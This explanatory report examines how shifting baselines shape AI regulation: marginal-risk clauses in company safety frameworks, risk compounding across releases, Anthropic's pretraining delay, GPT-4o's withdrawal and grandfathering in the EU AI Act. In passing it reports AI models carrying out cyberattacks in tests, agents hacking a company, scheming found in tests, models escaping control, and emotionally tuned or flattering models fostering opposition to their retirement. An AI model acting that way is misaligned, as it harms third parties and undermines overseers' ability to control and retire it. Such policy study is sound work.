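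The method breaks down when the disaster is large enough. Suppose officials value each life at €3 million, and a disaster would kill everyone in the EU, about 450 million people. Reducing the yearly chance of this by one in a million would then be worth €1.35 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of the Act's yearly cost. Nobody can tell a reduction of one in a million from no reduction, so almost any rule could be justified this way. Opponents could use the same reasoning with Nora Belrose's fear of permanent tyranny, since even a tiny probability of it would count heavily against a worldwide ban.

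The rate at which analysts discount the future also matters. The 2003 circular normally uses rates of 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 revision used 2 percent. €1 trillion of damage in 30 years counts as about €550 billion today at 2 percent, but only about €130 billion at 7 percent. By withdrawing the revision, the Trump administration also made distant disasters count for less in American assessments.

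The break-even calculation also applies to a delay. Leaving aside smaller harms, if postponing the EU's high-risk duties saves €68 million to €204 million a year, the delay is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of a €1 trillion disaster by more than about 1 to 2 in 10,000. Few people would expect postponing rules on hiring and credit software to raise the risk that much. A similar delay to rules for the most powerful models would be much harder to justify by its savings alone.

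## Company safety frameworks that compare each model with those already released

AI progress has no single date that separates before from after. The EU's AI Act had one, the date its duties would begin, so officials could compare Europe with and without the Act. In 2025 alone, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it would be hard to say which of these ended the old situation. Anyone who wants to stop at a particular model has to explain why they chose that one rather than the one before or after it.

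Developers often describe a new model as a modest step. *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had built two successors to its model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the stronger one a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. At the same time, it raised its rating for the risk that AI tampers with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents that included cyberattacks three of its models carried out during internal tests.

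Companies also don't need to decide again to continue, or to get permission as drug makers and reactor builders do. They have already hired researchers and rented chips, so the next training run goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The release date is also a poor starting point, because Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger successor heavily to write software and automate engineering.

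### The case for small steps

Developers defend frequent releases as the safer way to introduce a powerful technology. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and write rules. The company also learns from real use, and a fault in a weak model does less damage than the same fault in a strong one. Nora Belrose uses the same reasoning to object to a long pause, which she argues would end in a sudden leap.

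But people adapt during the time between steps, so small steps help less when they come quickly. If a school needs six months to adjust its exams to a new model and a stronger one arrives every two months, the school falls further behind with each release. Altman seems to have accepted part of this argument after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said OpenAI had paused training because of the breach, and developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" around new capabilities.

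Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, applied similar reasoning to human survival in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argued that people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's AI won't destroy humanity. Even a small step could be fatal if it came too soon. He also shared some of Belrose's worry about a leap after a period of restraint.

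A small step from one model to the next may still produce a large change in behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that its new models are unlikely to have a severe and pervasive but undetected tendency to pursue unintended aims. The company lists, as one limit of this argument, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

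### From open models to every model

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The idea became prominent in 2024 in a debate about open models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can download and run them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues complained that researchers often showed what an open model could help a criminal do without asking what the criminal could already do with a search engine. They wanted critics to establish the existing risk and defenses first, and then look for evidence that the model added to that risk. Most of the studies they reviewed had not done this.

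In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same comparison and advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

The leading companies wrote safety frameworks to try to supply the missing baseline. In these frameworks, a company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises to add safeguards, or stop, once a model has it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies hurry to prepare protections. He thought this could work even if the promises were not ironclad, because missing a public standard would be embarrassing.

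Anthropic's early promise was to limit the total level of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". A footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

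In February 2026 Anthropic made this reasoning, previously in a footnote, central to its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

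Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that a company's own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may use this argument to go ahead even if the total risk from the industry is high, but it must then report how its models compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects and how it has tried to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's regular risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so readers can at least see when the two differ.

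Anthropic made a stronger promise for when it is ahead. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But the delay may end when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each written a version of the rival clause by 2025.

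| Framework | What the company compares a model with | What it may do if a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel biological and chemical weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Continue partly because its own addition to the risk is small, after reporting its reasons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | For help with known biological or chemical weapons, the tools available in 2021 | Lower its safeguards, if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, it says so publicly and it stays more protective than the rival |
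| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | For misuse, what an attacker could do without the model's help | Make its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | No separate clause is needed, because a model that repeats what a rival's can do may not be unique |

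Anthropic and OpenAI use two baselines. They decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools available in a particular year, so a rival's new release doesn't change the comparison. But how they respond to the danger can depend on their rivals, whose models change every few months.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival prevents one kind of race, because if two companies both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. The condition does less when a third company makes no promises, because the first two could both lower their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than the third's.

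### Ten releases at 10 percent

Suppose a company adopts the rule that no new model may add more than 10 percent to the risk of the model before it. None of the four frameworks contains this exact rule, but it shows what happens when the baseline moves with each release. If the first model's risk is 100 and every release uses the full allowance, the risk grows as follows:

| Release | Risk | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the starting point |
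|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% higher | 10% higher |
| 2 | 121 | 10% higher | 21% higher |
| 5 | 161 | 10% higher | 61% higher |
| 10 | 259 | 10% higher | 159% higher |
| 20 | 673 | 10% higher | 573% higher |

If each release raises the risk by 10 percent, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1 to the power 10), and no release has broken the rule. If five companies compare their models with the riskiest one on the market, they can reach this level after two releases each.

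Risk need not grow in this way, because a new model may come with better safeguards and society may repair weaknesses that older models exposed. These changes could lower the starting risk while new models add to it. The calculation shows only that the rule would not prevent the growth, since it would catch a single large jump, such as the one Anthropic described with Mythos Preview, but not a series of small ones.

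A company could fix this by limiting the total increase in risk. If the limit were 50 percent above the starting level, the company could make four releases that each raised risk by 10 percent over the one before, but not a fifth. It would then have to reduce the risk before releasing anything else.

### Comparing with a fixed point

In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a trial that measured how much its models helped people with planning tasks related to biological weapons. Participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The Opus 4 score was about 2.5 times the internet-only score but only 1.5 times the Sonnet 4 score. The groups were small, so the margins of error were wide. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it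 could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold.

Even this baseline changes over time, because search engines now answer many questions with AI, and participants bring what they have learned from years of using chatbots into the control group. OpenAI's choice of 2021 fixes the baseline in principle, but researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for a study.

A company can also use a past trend as its fixed point. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company saw without significant help from AI. If the company compared each year only with the year before, progress could speed up by 20 percent a year, more than doubling its pace in four years, without ever meeting the threshold. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes close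 to this threshold, but it covered well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

Fixed comparison points go out of date as models improve. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, noted that GPT-4 was the latest public model when OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023. Within about a year, OpenAI had much stronger models, and tests had found scheming, an ability the framework did not cover, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Some critics had asked companies to define absolute risk above a given baseline. Pistillo proposed that standards bodies list the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous, much as the Sanders and Casar bill lists precursor traits, so that a company would notice when it was getting close.

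The other problem is that almost any leading model of 2026 gives an attacker more help than the tools of 2021 did, so a comparison with a baseline that old no longer separates a careful release from a reckless one. Raman and colleagues recommend choosing appropriate base cases to decide what counts as a "minimal" or "substantial" increase in risk, and adding a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain. A company that compared each new model with both the tools of a fixed year and its previous model would see whether safeguards were necessary and whether the latest increase in risk was unusually large.

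### Why marginal risk can be the right measure

Withholding a model does little good if people can already get the same ability elsewhere. If 95 percent of the people who would misuse a model could switch to a free one that works equally well, withholding it would prevent at most 5 percent of the misuse, while every doctor or programmer who would have used it well would lose something. A government that looked only at total risk might block the safest new model while leaving the most dangerous old one in use.

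This argument is strongest when the rival's model is open and people have already downloaded it, because nobody can recall it. It is weaker for a closed service, which the rival or a court could switch off, and weaker still for a model that a rival might release later. The argument also requires the two models to be equally easy to misuse. An expert may be able to misuse an older model that would be useless to a beginner, so a new model can greatly help everyone else even if it adds nothing for the expert.

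Comparing a model with those already released also works better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal needs only one capable model, so another similar one adds little risk of misuse, but every model that might escape control adds to the risk of an accident. If five companies each have a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4.9 percent. The fifth model adds nearly a full percentage point, although four similar ones already exist.

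The word "unavoidably" matters a great deal in Anthropic's definition. Each company can call its rivals' risk unavoidable because it can't control them, even if all the companies together could avoid it. This is close to the moral argument that someone else will build the technology anyway. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement about competitive pressure signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, called for tools to slow AI development across the whole frontier. If governments had such tools and used them, the risk from rivals would no longer be unavoidable, and much of the case for judging a company by its marginal risk would disappear.

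### Fish that nobody remembers

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal, so fish can slowly disappear without anyone recording a disaster. Pauly thought old anecdotes could correct this. For example, bluefin tuna were unremarkable in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s, when a colleague's grandfather was annoyed to find them tangled in his mackerel nets.

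Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found evidence of this among 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who had never seen those species in large numbers.

People's sense of what is normal in AI has moved even faster. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, and three years later companies use much stronger models every day. An engineer who joined an AI lab this year may consider a model that can break into computers ordinary, because she has never worked with one that couldn't.

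But losing fish is bad in itself, whereas a more capable model may be an improvement. People have also learned things since 2023, so someone who feared GPT-4's successors then may now have good reasons to worry less about some of them. A shift in the baseline is justified if it follows new evidence, such as years of safe use, and suspect if people have just got used to the risk. To tell which has happened, laboratories would have to keep old models and test results and repeat the same tests on new models, much as Pauly wanted scientists to use old catch records.

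The rules also change. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and its August risk report mentions updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter or clearer, but someone who reads only the latest version can't tell whether a model that passes today would have passed in 2023.

### Anthropic's six weeks

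On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay runs from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

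The new starting date is six weeks later than the one the company had planned. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it could lose nearly half of that lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the expected arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research, and its staff can still test ideas and use existing models while they wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to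 safety, which would slow it further.

Progress may still be faster than it was a year ago, since METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. If the next model would have taken twelve months at the old pace and six at the new one, a six-week delay would make it arrive after seven and a half months, four and a half months sooner than under the old trend. Before the delay, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even after a slowdown "progress will still seem fast".

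Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that this wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it repeats with every model. They explain that it still does little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The small differences between models make each release look harmless, and they also mean that a company loses little by holding the newest one back.

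Olle Häggström, who had criticized Bostrom's paper, thought the delay Amodei offered was far too small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to about 50 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85. He was comparing the delay with a halt, which Amodei rejects as "infeasible and undesirable".

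In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses another baseline to defend the company as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing rivals to copy them, though he acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so this claim is harder to check than a missed starting date, or even a forecast of two to three days.

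According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He also wants rules that would block the training of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Without such rules, Anthropic will judge its own progress in January, and a rival that kept to its schedule will not have to decide whether to extend a delay.

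## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the growth of dependence

Companies wrote their safety frameworks mainly to decide when to release a model, but withdrawing one can be harder than releasing it. OpenAI needed nobody's agreement to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. When it removed the model 15 months later, customers objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within a day.

### From launch to retirement

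OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other successor to the original default, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became the default and most users lost access to GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from around that time. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described work that depended on it. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 percent appealed to rights or fair treatment, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how many customers agreed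 with the protesters.

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that requests from paying customers led OpenAI to change course within 24 hours. Subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, but GPT-5 remained the default.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since made its newer models friendlier and easier to customize, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

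The figure of 0.1 percent makes the remaining GPT-4o users look fewer than they were. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and if one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. Paying users also had to pick the model from a menu, and since September OpenAI had sometimes moved sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice.

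Whether the August removal was a loss depends on the baseline. A subscriber in August 2025 had a much better chatbot than in April 2024, before GPT-4o existed, but had lost something compared with a ChatGPT that offered both models. The protesters used the second baseline, although the product they depended on was little more than a year old.

### How a release becomes the normal state

People first form habits as they learn how a model responds to them, and some become attached to it. Many others stay with the model the company selected, as people did in the experiments on defaults.

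People then reorganize their work around AI. A creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found significantly less stock trading during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of firms that had just published news. Presumably some investors waited instead of analyzing the news themselves. A firm that has laid off the people who used to do the work by hand can't return to the old method without hiring again.

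Other companies build GPT-4o into their own software. OpenAI kept the model available to developers when it retired it from ChatGPT, but four days later withdrew the version that had matched the one in ChatGPT. A developer who has tested a program with one version has to test it again with another, and the program's users may not know which model it contains.

Investors also come to depend on the revenue. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 percent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Suppose a firm borrows $10 million to build a product on a new model and expects to repay $3 million a year. A ban before the loan would only end the firm's plan, but a ban after one year would leave it owing $7 million, ignoring interest, with no revenue from the product to repay the debt. Consumers would lose much the same product either way, but after the loan the lenders and employees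 have a strong reason to fight the ban.

By this stage, groups are ready to lobby against a withdrawal. Wu found 61,846 original #Keep4o posts between August 2025 and March 2026, from a movement that did not exist before the first removal. The people who would benefit from a withdrawal are harder to organize, because someone who would otherwise become unhealthily attached to a chatbot next year doesn't know it yet.

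The historian Thomas Hughes called this process technological momentum. In his account, society can shape a young technology fairly easily, while an established one increasingly shapes society, as cars did in American cities.

### Laws that spare existing products

Legislators often regulate products already in use more lightly than new ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market (*Article 111*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

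The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed those duties, makes clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model. Suppose two companies sell identical software for ranking job applicants, one starting on December 1, 2027, and the other on December 3. The duties for such systems begin on December 2, so only the second company has to meet them. The first can keep selling new copies of the unchanged program for years, even though a wrongful rejection by its software harms an applicant just as much as one by the other company's.

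| Existing product | On the market before | What its provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | December 2, 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system built into a regulated product | August 2, 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 |
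| General-purpose AI model | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by December 2, 2026 |

The legislators explained in a recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that they wanted to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt and "avoid disruption to the market". These are reasons for a transition period, but they don't explain why a company should be able to sell new copies indefinitely.

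The exemption also gives companies an incentive to launch before the date and then leave the design alone, because redesigning a system, even to remove bias, may require them to meet all the duties. The exemption may not last long for AI, however. A hiring program built on someone else's model has to change when the developer withdraws that model, and the change may be significant enough for the duties to apply.

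The EU AI Act sets a compliance deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025, instead of exempting them. GPT-4o came out before that date, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to make it comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff and got no such grace period.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust cars raised from unpaved roads.

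Both sides of the AI debate can use Collingridge's dilemma. Nora Belrose and Adam Thierer stress that people learn what is wrong with a technology by using it, while supporters of a pause stress that by then it may be too late to act. Collingridge himself wanted decision-makers to rely on choices they could easily reverse rather than on better forecasts, so that they could still change a technology after it had spread.

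GPT-4o fits the dilemma only partly. OpenAI learned about some of the model's faults from its use. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The obstacle to removing GPT-4o was customers' opposition, since OpenAI was technically able to switch it off at any time. OpenAI overcame that opposition by keeping the model for six more months and offering a friendlier replacement. A warm and capable chatbot had become hard to remove, but GPT-4o itself could be replaced. OpenAI had met much less protest in April 2025 when it retired GPT-4, the model at which the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop, from ChatGPT.

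### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy intervened when ChatGPT was four months old. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, finding no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. OpenAI blocked Italian users on March 31. In an April 12 statement, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante promised to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The Associated Press story *OpenAI* (Chan, 2023) reported that the service was back on April 28. OpenAI had added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

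Researchers disagree about how much losing ChatGPT affected Italian programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that their output on GitHub fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used more than four times as many programmers and found no such collapse. Experienced programmers showed no overall change, apart from a small drop in routine tasks. Less experienced ones produced more and better code, perhaps because they no longer had to find ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate fall of 8.7 percent in developers' productivity.

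All these estimates may understate what an effective ban would do, because some Italians evaded the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, which relies on OpenAI's technology.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares in the Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could help with most did about 9 percent worse than shares in less exposed firms, after a comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The effect was larger for smaller and newer firms, but the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

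Losing four weeks' use can't by itself explain the 9 percent fall. If investors value a firm at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6 percent (1 divided by 180). Most of the fall must reflect fears about later years, such as further bans, or other differences between the firms. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after the service returned, which is consistent with either explanation.

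Their later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), measures dependence more directly. It found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same firms, and that forecast accuracy also fell.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, was already calling ChatGPT a work tool and warning that the country would fall behind the rest of Europe. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Jeremy Bertomeu complained that nobody had asked for the ban and that regulators should first weigh costs and benefits and consult the public. His argument puts the burden of proof on the regulator and treats a four-month-old service as the baseline. But the EU's data protection law had applied since 2018. If that law is the baseline, OpenAI made the change by collecting the data and had to show that it was entitled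 to do so.

The Italian case supports Collingridge's claim that change is easy early on. OpenAI changed its service within a month, and the disruption seems to have been modest. The case gives less support to his claim that nobody can foresee the problems at that stage. The Garante knew about the privacy problem, and in February 2023 it had blocked the companion app Replika partly because of the risk to emotionally vulnerable people. It had not yet applied that worry to ChatGPT, which few people then thought of as a companion.

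### Chinese models in American software

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which presents this use as a dependence to break. The investigators took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

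According to Smalley's summary of the warning in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), removing the models would take several years and billions of dollars if they became established. In their foreword to the findings (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs base those figures on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. They expect the same pattern in AI, but write that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work".

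Months may be more realistic for a single program, since a firm can often connect its software to a different model without rebuilding everything. Finding every copy of a downloadable model is harder, because a developer can modify it, rename it and put it into a product that other firms buy, and nobody has to record where it came from. No one can switch off all the copies centrally, the way OpenAI switched off GPT-4o.

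Huawei fits Collingridge's dilemma poorly because officials had the information early but did not act on it. A House committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, when replacing it would still have been fairly cheap. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion replacement program. Officials may have failed to act because the phone companies saved money immediately, while taxpayers paid later.

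The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This would make a model easier to replace if it proved dangerous, which is close to what Collingridge advised, though the record can't show whether a model is dangerous. The chairs also want an American open-weight model that can compete on price. As with GPT-4o, a model is easier to leave when there is a good alternative.

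### When wide use is evidence of value

Someone could reply that the chairs are mistaking customer satisfaction for dependence. Firms chose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough, and people came back to GPT-4o every day when they could have used something else. Millions of such choices contain information that no regulator has, and a government that ignores them will probably ban things people have good reasons to want.

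Continued use of a model is good evidence of its usefulness when people can compare the alternatives, leave easily and bear the consequences of their choice themselves. Otherwise, it may show only that leaving is hard. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year with its current model and would save $120,000 with another, but switching would cost $50,000. A manager who looks two years ahead will stay, because the extra savings over that time would be only $40,000. A new firm, with no switching cost, would choose the other model. The first firm's decision to stay shows that the better model's advantage is smaller than the cost of switching, so the choices of new customers are better evidence of which model is more useful.

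Another check is to interrupt the habit. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards those people used it less and wanted less money to give it up again, so part of their earlier attachment had come from habit. We would learn more from a similar experiment with chatbots than from another count of users. Italy's ban came closest, but it ended quickly and many people could get around it.

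The GPT-4o protests are mixed evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them as grief for a lost companion rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the users' loyalty is partly a symptom of the problem. But some of Lai's users also complained that GPT-5 was worse at creative work, and OpenAI changed its next models in response to the criticism. The user who missed Rui may also have had a reason of the kind G. A. Cohen defended, attachment to a particular thing even when something better is available.

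People's use of a technology is even weaker evidence about whether it harms others. The rural phone companies were right that Huawei's equipment suited them, but using it put the whole country's networks at risk. Similarly, a popular model may help everyone who uses it and still make cyberattacks on other people easier.

The cost of leaving a product matters even when it isn't evidence of the product's value, because users bear it, though mostly only once. If withdrawing a model would cost its users $50 million and the model does $10 million more harm a year than its replacement, the harm avoided equals the cost after five years. Notice can reduce the cost. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, by which time subscribers had already had six months to move their work. If a government treated the cost of leaving as a reason never to withdraw a product, a company could protect itself from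 regulation by getting many people to use its product quickly.
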